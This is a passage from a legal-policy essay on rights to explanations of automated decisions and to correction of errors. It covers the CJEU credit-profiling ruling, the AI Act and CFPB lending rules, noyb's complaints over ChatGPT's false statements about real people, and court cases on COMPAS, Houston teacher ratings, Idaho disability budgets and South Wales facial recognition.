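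The CJEU held that a company cannot meet this test by sending the customer a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. Someone who asks only for the algorithm may therefore be asking for the wrong thing. The judges suggested that, for a credit profile, the Vienna court could accept a simpler explanation that told CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is very close to a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and Mittelstadt had helped to propose in the same year that they denied a right to explanation existed.

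The words "actually applied" may prove just as important. The company had described equal weighting, but the real profile suggested otherwise. The CJEU said the company would have to explain the discrepancy if the Vienna court confirmed it. The wording also creates a problem for any controller that relies on a post-hoc explanation, because even a plausible explanation fails to describe the procedure actually applied if it doesn't match what the model did. A careful controller would therefore check the explanation against reruns of the model before sending it.

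The judgment is less exact about how much detail is enough. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the customer must be able to understand which of her data the company used "and how they have been used". The corresponding sentence of the judgment mentions only which data were used. The press release is not binding, but a duty to explain a procedure would make little sense if it left out the "how". The CJEU also did not rule on the individual items in the Vienna expert's list, because it interprets the law and leaves the dispute itself to the national court.

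### Who gets to see the trade secret

The company's real defence was secrecy, and the ruling moves the decision on that defence to the data protection authority or the court. A controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the material to the authority or court, which weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the customer may see. It can order full disclosure, partial disclosure or, presumably, a summary that leaves out the sensitive parts. Under Recital 63, the weighing should not end with the customer receiving nothing.

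Austrian law generally excluded access when it would compromise a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because the competing interests must be weighed case by case and a member state cannot decide the outcome in advance.

In its questions, the Vienna court used "black box" to mean the closed procedure rather than the scoring system. In that procedure, a judge sees the secret material and the customer does not, and the court asked what rights she must have in return. The answer does not address this. She may end up with an explanation she can't verify and have to trust that an official has compared it with the real method. That is still a large improvement on trusting the company, though how large depends on whether the authority employs anyone who can read a scoring model and whether it has time to do so for a ten-euro phone contract.

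### A procedure that nobody can state

Everything on the expert's list suggests that Dun & Bradstreet used a fairly ordinary points system, with a few factors and a value for each, which someone at the company could have explained in a page. The case was about secrecy, and it doesn't directly address what happens when a bank uses a neural network whose reasoning its own engineers cannot describe.

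In one sentence of the 2025 judgment, the judges wrote that the complexity of the operations cannot relieve the controller of its duty to explain. The wording of the Austrian ruling of 2019 had seemed to let a company withhold an explanation if it gave sufficient reasons for doing so. Since the 2025 judgment, a company can no longer justify withholding one by claiming that its model is too complicated.

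But the bank's model may be hard to explain, and whether the bank can meet its duty depends on how strictly one reads the test. On a strict reading, it must state the principles that the model applied. Nobody can do this for a large network as they can for a points system, so the bank would have to choose another model or stop deciding automatically. On a more lenient reading, it need only tell the applicant which data the model used and how changes to them would have altered the result, which engineers can find out by rerunning the model.

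The lenient reading seems more likely. The judges relied on official guidelines that say a controller should find simple ways to describe "the rationale behind, or the criteria relied on" in a decision, and need not always give a complex explanation of the algorithm. They also gave the changed-data approach as an example of what a court could accept. But they wrote "could", and they were discussing profiling like that in CK's case, so a court might require more when the stakes are higher than a phone contract.

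Even under the lenient version, a lender must give an applicant more than a single convenient counterfactual. If her postcode counted against her, the lender can't mention only her income, because the CJEU requires an explanation that lets her understand which of her personal data were used in the decision. Once she knows about the postcode, she can ask whether the lender should be using it.

This approach is harder to apply to language models. Suppose a bank has one read a loan applicant's whole file and answer yes or no. If the applicant asks which data it used, the bank can only say "all of it", which doesn't help her. If the model's answers also vary by chance, changing the file changes only the probability of approval. The bank might find that the model approves the original file in 30 runs out of 100, and in 70 if the applicant's job title is different. An honest letter would have to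 tell her that her job title counted heavily against her and that chance also played a part. Probably no bank would want to send this letter, and a judge could well ask why the bank let such a system decide.

A bank in this position can switch to a model that people can understand, or have an employee actually make the decision. The second option is cheaper, but it perversely removes the clearest basis for demanding an explanation under Article 15, because a decision really made by a human no longer falls under Article 22. There is still some room to argue that the right extends further, since Article 15 requires the information "at least" for solely automated decisions.

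### The deployer who cannot see the model

The controller often has neither the model nor access to it. For example, a company that screens job applicants may send each CV to another firm's service, which is built on a third firm's language model. According to Piernot, when a rejected candidate asks why, the company's records typically show what went into the service and what came out, but not the version of the model, the instructions it received, the documents it retrieved, the cut-off score or any later processing that shaped the result. The supplier may also have replaced the model since.

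The SCHUFA ruling solves this problem for one arrangement. If the supplier, as a controller, calculates a score for the candidate and the employer draws strongly on it, the supplier has made an automated decision. It then owes the candidate the explanation directly, so she can go to the firm that has the evidence. CK was in the same situation, since the phone company refused her and the credit agency had to explain.

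If the supplier merely provides the software, or processes CVs on the employer's instructions, the employer will usually be the only controller. It must explain the procedure "actually applied" to the candidate, but has no way to see it. Nothing in the judgment excuses a controller because its supplier will not disclose how the software works. If it did, any company could escape the duty by outsourcing. The trade-secret procedure does not fit well either, because it requires the controller to give the protected information to the data protection authority, and this employer does not have it. The GDPR allows the authority to demand information from a firm that processes data on a controller's behalf, so the authority may be able to obtain what the employer cannot, but the candidate has no such power.

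In practice, a deployer can address this in the contract it signs before using the system. It can insist on being told which model version produced each result, notice before the supplier changes the model, access to the old version for as long as people can still complain, and help answering complaints. A large bank can get these terms, but a small employer that subscribes to a service on standard terms probably can't. The small employer still has the same legal duty, and if it can't get the evidence, it can have someone read the CVs. Relaxing the duty would make job candidates suffer for a choice they had no part in, even though the duty seems harsh on small employers.

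### The explanation right in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds a right to an explanation that extends to decisions not based "solely" on automated processing. Article 86 covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from most of the "high-risk" systems listed in Annex III, including those for recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits. A person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, so it will mainly cover decisions in which a human took part.

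| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must explain | The controller | The deployer |
| Which decisions | Significant decisions by automated processing of personal data, with or without AI | Significant decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems in Annex III |
| If a human took the final decision | No clear right, unless the human drew strongly on an automated score | The right still applies |
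| What the person learns | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

An employer could describe a system's role without knowing how the system works. It might write that the software ranked the candidate 40th out of 200 and that a recruiter interviewed the first 20. That is useful, but it doesn't tell the candidate why she came 40th, which is what she most wants to know. The value of Article 86 depends on whether "the main elements of the decision" include that reason. If courts decide that they do, a deployer using a supplier's opaque model will face the same difficulty as under the GDPR, but won't be able to avoid it by having a human make the decision.

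It is also unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, adopted a law to simplify the AI Act on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026). The agreed text postpones the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 (Digital Watch, *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties and was originally due to apply from August 2026, so a person might try to use it now. A deployer could reply that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules take effect. Another, practical objection is that the postponed duties include the supplier's obligation to give deployers the information they need to interpret a system's output.

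Borrowers have further rights under the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. When a lender uses automated processing to assess creditworthiness, the consumer can ask for a human review and a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic involved. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) points out that the directive's language resembles the GDPR's, which makes the GDPR an important guide to what the explanation must contain. If so, the CJEU's test from the case about CK's phone contract could apply to loans that a bank employee approves or refuses in person.

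### Proposals to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal replaced the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which controllers may make them. The conditions were largely the old ones, but the change of form mattered to privacy groups because a prohibition with exceptions tends to be read more strictly than a permission with conditions. The Commission also wanted to clarify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken it.

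Member governments have resisted the first change and kept much of the second. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the apparent removal of the new structure from the Council's text in March in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU's April explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirms that the compromise preserves the prohibition with its limited exceptions. The compromise also keeps the clarification about contracts, in a recital. That clarification would make it easier for a lender to justify a fully automated refusal. It could also bring more people within the right to an explanation, since a lender that dropped its token human reviewer could no longer argue that a human had decided.

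The amendments in a May draft by the Council of the EU (2026) leave the "meaningful information" wording of Article 15 unchanged, but they would let a controller charge for an access request, or refuse it, if the controller could prove that the person made it with abusive intent. One example in the draft is someone who provokes a refusal in order to demand compensation. The change would give a company that does not want to explain its model another reason to cite for refusing.

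None of this is law. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament has received more than 1,000 amendments and has not yet agreed its own position (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). Rudl (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026) expects it to do so in February, and negotiations over a final text can begin only after that. Until negotiations end, Article 22 stands as adopted in 2016, and a controller owes its customers the explanation that CK won.

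## When a company says it cannot give reasons or correct an error

In CK's case, the European judges held that a complicated model does not release a company from its duty to explain. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer finance, had told American lenders much the same three years earlier. Both rejected the argument that the law cannot require what nobody can do. OpenAI has used a version of this argument about false statements that its chatbot, ChatGPT, made about real people, with rather more success.

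### Reasons for a refused loan

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids American lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. It also entitles a customer to the specific, principal reasons when a lender turns down her application or cuts her credit line. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires those reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". According to the CFPB (2024), the duty to give reasons is meant to make it harder for lenders to discriminate unnoticed and to show customers what to improve or which mistake to challenge.

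This duty is narrower than the one in the GDPR. A lender must name the factor that counted against the customer, but it does not have to explain how that factor relates to repaying a loan. Engineers can usually find the factor by rerunning the model, though they have some freedom in choosing it. Under the commentary, a lender may compare the customer either with people who barely passed or with all applicants. That choice can change the main reason, whether the lender uses Shapley values or a simpler method.

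In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (May 2022), the CFPB concluded that a lender must give specific reasons for refusing credit even when its algorithms are too complex for it to identify those reasons accurately. The duty applies whatever technology the lender uses, including "black-box" models. Lenders do not have to use such models, so a lender that cannot explain its refusals must make its credit decisions another way.

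A second circular, 2023-03, followed in September 2023 and dealt with lenders that tick the closest match on the checklist of common reasons in the CFPB's sample forms. The CFPB said that this breaks the law if the reason ticked is not the real one. If an algorithm rejects someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" is probably not an adequate reason, even if the lender treats profession as a guide to future income. A lender that cuts a customer's credit because of where he shops probably can't just write "purchasing history" either, and may have to name the type of shop or goods. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission, another federal regulator, alleged that the card company CompuCredit had limited customers' credit lines partly because they used pawn shops and night clubs.

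### What the withdrawal changed

The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents on 12 May 2025, under new leadership. The law firm Morgan Lewis lists both circulars among them in its *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*. The bureau did not dispute anything in the documents in its notice of withdrawal, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). It had adopted a general policy of not issuing guidance. According to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the bureau called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" in the notice, but would not enforce or rely on the documents while it reviewed them.

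The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act, and the law has not changed on this point. The circulars were policy statements that told enforcement agencies how the CFPB read the law. Under the commentary on Regulation B, a lender still does not comply "by simply checking the closest identifiable factor listed". A lender could now argue in court that its model is too complex for the rule, with no official document that says otherwise, but it would be asking the court to invent an exception that isn't in the text.

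The practical loss may be larger. Morgan Lewis reports that the CFPB has dismissed most of its enforcement actions since February 2025. State attorneys general and private claimants can still bring cases, but a customer who receives a vague letter has little cause to suspect that the real reason was different.

### A pattern that nobody intended

Even an honest letter explains only the customer's own case. Suppose a lender refuses a woman because she has been in her job for less than two years. The reason is specific and true, but she cannot tell from it that the model refuses far more women than men, perhaps because more women have recently returned from a career break.

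Until July 2026, Regulation B addressed this with the "effects test", which dated from 1977. The test made lenders liable for unequal effects, intended or not, on much the same terms as employers are for their hiring methods. It suited opaque models well because nobody had to look inside them. An expert could count approvals and refusals, then look for a less discriminatory alternative by testing whether a model without the job-length input predicted defaults as accurately.

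The CFPB removed the test in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. Regulation B now states that the Act does not provide for it. Under the new commentary, a neutral criterion is unlawful only if it works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and someone "designed or applied" it intending to favour or disadvantage people on that basis. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* quotes the commentary. It was published by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which campaigns for borrowers and strongly opposes the rule.

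With a trained model, it's often hard to find anyone who had such an intention. The developer supplied past loans and asked for a prediction of who would default, and the training process determined how much weight job length got. Better interpretability would not solve this, because the law requires a person to have had the intention. A claimant would need evidence about the people involved, such as emails, their reasons for including an input, or a decision to keep the model after a test had shown the disparity. Even that decision may not be enough, because someone can know about an effect without wanting it. The rule may also discourage lenders from testing, since a lender that never measures the disparity has no damaging report to disclose.

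Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's note to lenders, warns that lenders may still be liable for unequal effects under the Fair Housing Act and state laws. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages and other loans secured on a home. For a car loan or a credit card, a customer's protection depends on her state's law, and NCLC lists New York, California, Illinois, Massachusetts and New Jersey among the states with strong laws.

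The CFPB may also have misread the Act in saying that its text does not support the effects test. NCLC argues that Congress had in mind *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 Supreme Court employment decision that allowed claims of this kind, and that regulators of both parties accepted them for decades. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, and the National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the rule. The case does not affect the duty to give reasons, which the rule did not change.

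### False statements that OpenAI could not correct

In April 2024 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, complained to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT had repeatedly got wrong. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date because it could not correct such data. It could block answers to prompts that contained his name, but only by blocking everything about him. He also asked what data OpenAI held on him and where they came from, and noyb says he got no proper answer.

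noyb's second complaint concerned a much worse falsehood than a wrong birthday. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never been accused of a crime, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. noyb's *Complaint* (2025), filed in Norway in March, points out that ChatGPT got his home town and the number of his sons right. noyb wants the regulator to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust the model so that it produces accurate results about him.

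OpenAI does have difficulty correcting such errors. A bank that has recorded the wrong birthday can find the entry and change it, but a language model has no such entry. OpenAI told Canadian regulators that training repeatedly adjusts billions of parameters, that each adjustment depends on all the earlier ones, and that nobody keeps an index of which text affected which parameter. In Holmen's case there may never have been a false source to correct, since a model that predicts likely words can generate a claim about a crime that appears in no source.

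### What the GDPR requires

Article 5 of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and controllers must take "every reasonable step" to erase or rectify inaccurate data. Article 16 gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them rectified. The word "reasonable" leaves OpenAI some room under Article 5, but Article 16 has no similar qualifier. The GDPR makes exceptions for impossibility elsewhere. Article 19, for example, requires a controller that corrects data to inform everyone it has sent them to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A court could well infer that the legislators deliberately left such an exception out of Article 16.

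Article 11 of the GDPR does excuse a controller from giving someone access to their data or correcting it, if the controller has no need to know who the people in its data are and can show that it cannot identify that person. The exemption ends once the person supplies information that identifies them. OpenAI gave roughly this answer to a person who asked for all the personal data about them in its training material. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), OpenAI said it has no index of people and can only search for something specific, such as an email address. It searched for the person's email address, found nothing, and promised to filter their verified details out of future training.

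The commission closed the case as settled, but this is weak support for OpenAI's position because the person had written back to say they were still dissatisfied, and the commission treated their later silence as agreement. OpenAI's answer is also more convincing for training data than for what ChatGPT tells its users. For example, anyone in Trondheim who read about a local father of three called Arve Hjalmar Holmen could easily have identified him.

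OpenAI also warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes. A task force of European data protection authorities found such warnings useful for transparency but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance* reported. Readers can't learn from a general warning that Holmen is innocent.

### Still waiting for Ireland

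Neither of noyb's complaints has produced a decision. Both have gone to the Irish commission, which is the lead regulator for OpenAI because the company's European base is in Dublin. The first reached a complaint-handling unit there in January 2025, and noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still showed it as pending late that year. In late 2026 noyb also listed the second, Holmen's complaint, as pending, with no entry since June 2025.

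Italy moved faster, but to little effect. Its regulator, the Garante, temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023 and fined OpenAI €15 million in a decision dated November 2024. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls the fine the only one of its kind. A court in Rome annulled it on 18 March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close*, the judge ruled only that the Garante had lost the power to decide the case when Ireland became the lead authority in February 2024, and did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. Even if the fine had been upheld, it would not have settled whether a company may refuse to correct a chatbot, because it concerned matters such as the legal basis for training, age checks and an unreported data breach.

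### Excuse, substitute or ban

If a regulator accepts that OpenAI cannot repair the model, it can excuse the company, allow a substitute that keeps the falsehood from reaching users, or rule that a system that cannot meet the duty may not be used to produce statements about people.

Retraining a large model to fix one birthday would be absurd, and "every reasonable step" surely does not require it, but the company still has to consider other ways to fix the error. A correction that is impossible now may also become possible later. In 2024 OpenAI said that it could not block the complainant's birthday without blocking everything else about him. By 2026 it was telling Canadian regulators that it could block single details about a public figure and leave the rest. Nobody has shown that the complaints led to this improvement, but a company that the law had already excused would have had less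 reason to seek one.

Canada's federal privacy office and its counterparts in Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta investigated the models behind early versions of ChatGPT and published their findings in May 2026. The *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026) summarises them. The regulators accepted that it may be "almost impossible" to guarantee that ChatGPT will never repeat a known falsehood, and that blocking information might be the only alternative to correcting it. They still found a violation. OpenAI blocked information only if it could verify that the information was about the person who asked, so someone with a common name could be left without a remedy. OpenAI also could not say how often that happened.

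OpenAI has since added the finer blocking and can now make ChatGPT search the web when someone asks about a person who has requested a correction. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada now considers this an adequate way to get outputs corrected, provided the company keeps working on the cases it cannot yet handle. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) agrees that web search stopped ChatGPT from calling Holmen a murderer, but objects that the false data may remain inside the model and that the GDPR also covers data a company does not share. Lawyers disagree about whether a model's parameters contain personal data. Holmen is harmed by what other people read, so a substitute for correction that reliably stops ChatGPT from repeating the story gives him most of what he needs.

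Neither web search nor blocking reliably prevents false statements. ChatGPT does not search the web for every question, and a block stops only a falsehood that someone has already reported. OpenAI's own figures suggest that new falsehoods have become rarer. On a test designed to draw out false statements about people, a group of its models averaged 41% accuracy without web access. GPT-5-Thinking later had an error rate of 3.7% on short biographies without the web and 1% with it. However, the two tests are different, and the biographies were of notable people, who appear often in training data, so the results reveal little about how a model would describe a private person in Trondheim.

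The best argument for the third option comes from noyb's lawyer Maartje de Graaf, who said in 2024 that a system that can't produce accurate and transparent results "cannot be used to generate data about individuals". Read literally, that would rule out most chatbots. A milder version would have a chatbot decline questions about private individuals unless it can point to a source. This filter would apply to everyone before anyone complains, and it would have protected Holmen, who found the story only because he asked about himself. It would make chatbots slightly less useful. Public figures would need separate treatment, since a politician should not be able to use a wrong birthday to stop a chatbot from discussing his record.

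The regulators in British Columbia and Alberta came closer to a ban, but for a different reason. Their provinces' laws require consent for the personal data that OpenAI collected from the web, and they found that the company had not obtained that consent and could not. Filtering the outputs could not fix this. The two regulators still joined the other offices in monitoring the improvements.

American law already takes the third option for loans, and there is a good reason to be stricter there. A filter can stop a false sentence from reaching a reader, but it cannot supply a reason that the lender doesn't have, and the CFPB said a lender may not send a plausible one from the checklist instead. The lender can also find out before it uses a model whether it can explain the refusals. If it can't, and Rudin is right about readable models, the lender may lose little by switching to one.

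## Secret methods in decisions by public bodies

When a public body relies on a secret method, the people affected can make legal arguments that a bank's customers cannot. In the United States, the Fourteenth Amendment forbids states from taking anyone's life, liberty or property without due process, which usually means notice and a fair hearing. Property includes a teacher's contract and a disabled person's care benefits. Europeans can rely on the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, on equality law and on freedom of information laws.

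The secret method often belongs to a supplier, and the agency itself may never have seen it. The court then has to decide whether the agency may still act on the method's result.

### A risk score at sentencing

Police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting in 2013. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to lesser charges, including attempting to flee the police. His pre-sentence report contained scores from COMPAS, a program that uses a questionnaire and a criminal record to estimate how likely someone is to reoffend. All three scores were high, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). The judge cited the scores, among other considerations, and sent him to prison for six years.

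Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, would not reveal how the program weighs its factors, calling the method a trade secret. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the tool's scientific validity without that information, so the use of the tool denied him due process. The Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument in July 2016. The justices reasoned that Loomis could check his own answers and criminal record for mistakes, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence.

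By checking his answers, the defendant could have found a wrong date of birth, but not whether the program gave too much weight to his age. His complaint was about the weighting, and the justices responded by limiting how judges may use the score. Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* quotes Justice Ann Walsh Bradley as saying that they allowed COMPAS "by circumscribing its use". A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Today's General Counsel's *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing* reports that officials must also warn judges that the method is secret and that nobody has validated it in Wisconsin.

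A judge who is warned that a score may be unreliable, but not told in which direction or by how much, can only ignore the warning or guess. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case. Northpointe had offered to file a brief, but the other justices had turned it down.

Little changed afterwards. Northpointe's parent company announced in equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* that the state could continue to use the product. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. The weights are still secret, but they may not be very sophisticated, since Rudin's list of three rules predicted rearrest about as well as the product did.

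### Teacher ratings in Houston

The Houston school district began rating its teachers in 2011 with EVAAS, a statistical model from the software company SAS. The model compared the growth in a teacher's students' test scores with the state average. SAS divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, and sorted teachers into five bands. A teacher at −1.99 was "below" average and one at −2.01 was "well below", although the union's expert saw no meaningful difference between the two. The district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

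SAS refused to show its code to the teachers or to the school district. In the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, Judge Stephen Smith noted that the school district did not check the scores itself or pay anyone else to. The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher would get, and he still could not reproduce the scores. The school district also admitted that it would not promptly correct a score it knew to be wrong. It would have had to pay SAS to rerun the whole analysis, which might have changed every other teacher's report.

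Smith saw a deeper problem in the fact that each score depended on all the others, because a teacher could verify her own only with data on every teacher's students. A Houston teacher could not even check what had gone into her score, as Loomis could.

The teachers' best precedent was *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982). Two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs over a drug test, and the laboratory destroyed their urine samples before the controllers could have them retested. A federal appeals court overturned the dismissals, even though the controllers had been able to question the laboratory's director about its methods. Smith held that teachers, too, must have a chance to test the accuracy of the evidence against them. By accuracy he meant only that SAS had used the right data and done its own calculation properly, not that the result measured good teaching.

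The district objected that the Constitution does not entitle teachers to put SAS out of business. Smith agreed, but answered that the district could not use SAS's secrets to justify violating its employees' rights. He wrote that if a public agency bases high-stakes decisions on a secret algorithm and cannot give people due process, the remedy is "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". The district would then have to find another way to judge its teachers.

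The district also argued, as Wisconsin had, that the score was only one factor. Smith did not believe this, because the district had made low scores an official ground for not renewing a contract, and he thought no hearing officer could freely disregard them. He mentioned *Loomis* in a footnote, describing the score there as "non-determinative". The two rulings are therefore consistent, but the distinction depends on how much a score actually influenced a decision. An outsider can rarely find that out, though Houston had put its targets in writing.

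Smith dismissed the teachers' other claims. He held that the district needed only a rational measure of teaching, even if it wasn't a good one, and that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". Under this ruling, a district may fire teachers based on a rather poor formula if the teachers can check that the district applied it correctly.

His ruling allowed the due process claim to go to trial, but the two sides settled that October, and the teachers never learned whether their scores were right. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) report in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* that the district agreed not to use EVAAS to dismiss teachers who could not challenge their scores. It also agreed to consult a panel that included teachers about its appraisals, and paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs, according to a press release from the AFT, the national teachers' union.

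### Disability budgets in Idaho

Medicaid, the American public health coverage programme for people with low incomes or disabilities, pays for the help that lets adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho live at home. In 2011 the state cut many of their budgets. It called the reasons "trade secrets" and would not disclose the formula, according to the *K.W. v. Armstrong* case page of the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represents them. K.W. is one of the people who sued in January 2012.

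In March 2012, less than eight weeks after the plaintiffs sued, the state agreed to the *Preliminary Injunction* issued by the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho. The injunction restored the plaintiffs' services and required the state to give every version of its budget spreadsheets, unredacted, to any participant who asked. Members of the public could also request them.

The spreadsheets used arithmetic that anyone with a calculator could have followed. *Memorandum Decision & Order*, an early ruling in the case by the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, describes how the program calculated the budget of a woman called K.C. It started from a constant of $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her type of living situation, and made similar adjustments until it reached a total. But the district court later found that the letters sent to participants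 made it very hard for them to determine why their budgets had fallen, and a federal appeals court agreed in 2015 that the state had to write better ones.

Disclosure also let the plaintiffs attack the formula itself. The injunction covered the data behind the statistical analysis that the state had used to build the formula. In March 2016 Judge Lynn Winmill held that the tool was so unreliable and arbitrary that it violated due process. The Idaho plaintiffs, who had already seen the calculations, thus got the formula struck down, whereas the Houston teachers had won a chance to check the calculations in their case.

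The state settled and promised a new tool. The court approved the agreement in January 2017, with a goal of finishing within about two years. A working group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers compared three options, and the state chose the Supports Intensity Scale. In this assessment, a trained interviewer rates how much support a person needs with 49 activities. Apparently no one thought to ask whether participants could see the manual that tells interviewers how to score.

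In late 2021, the plaintiffs' lawyers asked the state to give participants the manual. The state was willing, but the publisher, the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities, refused to allow this under any circumstances, even though it sold copies on its public website. The state therefore asked the court for permission to withhold the manual.

In *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2023), Magistrate Judge Candy Dale of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho did not accept the state's proposal to give participants only their ratings on every item and the key to the scoring scale. She thought this might not be enough, because only the manual told interviewers what to consider when they rated an item such as "interacting with community members". Without the manual, she wrote, the assessment "remains a black box for participants", who could not show that an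 interviewer had applied it wrongly. She did not order the state to give everyone a copy. The state could set conditions on access, or pay independent assessors who knew the manual to help people appeal.

This black box was a book of instructions for interviewers, and the ruling would apply equally to a paper form. The ruling also left the plaintiffs without their new tool. The publisher had already declined to renew its contract and would no longer work with Idaho. The court confirmed the ruling in March 2024, and the state had to start again.

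By then the state had missed a court deadline of June 2022, and in March 2025 Winmill held it in contempt. In his *Memorandum Decision & Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2025), he blamed the state for deciding by itself to postpone the launch when federal officials wanted it to run the old and new systems side by side, though he called the question "a close call". He did not blame it for choosing a secret tool, since nobody had foreseen the problem. He also wrote that he had learned, "some might say the hard way", that federal courts are not at their best when they supervise the reform of a state agency.

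A special master, an outside expert who helps carry out a settlement, has worked on the case since late 2024. The state was still choosing a new assessment in September 2025, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025). Pi and colleagues describe the reform as incomplete in 2026.

The delay has hurt participants less than one might expect, because each person's budget stays at the highest level it has reached since July 2011 until the new system is ready, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. But participants also need providers to supply the care, and a 2026 bill would take back part of a pay rise for those providers. News From The States reports that some lawmakers say the state gave that rise partly so it could use a new budget tool, which never came.

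### Facial recognition in South Wales

The central question in the American cases was what a person needs to challenge an individual decision. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales considered what a public body must find out for itself before it uses a system on anyone.

South Wales Police used live facial recognition to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The force used the cameras near Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, when he was out in Cardiff before Christmas 2017 and at a protest the following March. He argued, among other things, that the force had neglected its duty under the Equality Act 2010 to consider whether the software might discriminate by race or sex.

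His expert could not say whether it did without details of the faces the developer had used to train it, and the supplier regarded those details as commercially confidential. A witness for the company said that the training data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnic groups, but nobody could test this.

The judges thought the supplier's attitude understandable but held that it did not help the force, whose duty was "non-delegable", meaning that the force could not leave it to anyone else. The force had never tried to establish, directly or through an independent tester, that the software was free of unacceptable bias. An officer checked each match before anyone acted on it, but the judges pointed out that people also misidentify faces. The force's figures on false matches were not enough either. The system deleted the data of everyone it did not match,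 so nobody knew how many people of each group had walked past, and so nobody could calculate an error rate for each group.

Bridges won on this ground without evidence that the software was biased. He also won because the force's rules gave officers too much discretion over where to put the cameras and whom to put on the watchlist, and because its data protection assessment was inadequate.

South Wales Police stopped using the live system and, with London's Metropolitan Police, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test the software. The laboratory's 2023 report found no statistically significant difference in false matches between ethnic groups at the setting it recommended, but at looser settings the software wrongly flagged black people more often than people from other groups. South Wales Police then resumed live use. The laboratory needed volunteers and a copy of the software,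 but no training data from the supplier. Facial recognition is the only system among these cases that is probably inscrutable, but the laboratory could still measure its errors.

### Fraud scores and electricity discounts

The Dutch government's System Risk Indication (SyRI) combined records on matters such as work, tax, housing and benefits to flag people who might be committing fraud. The government kept the risk model and its indicators secret because fraudsters who knew them could change their behaviour. This is a more respectable reason for secrecy than protecting a supplier's profits. But it is a weaker reason for hiding indicators that people can't easily change, such as age, and weaker still for not telling people that the system had examined them.

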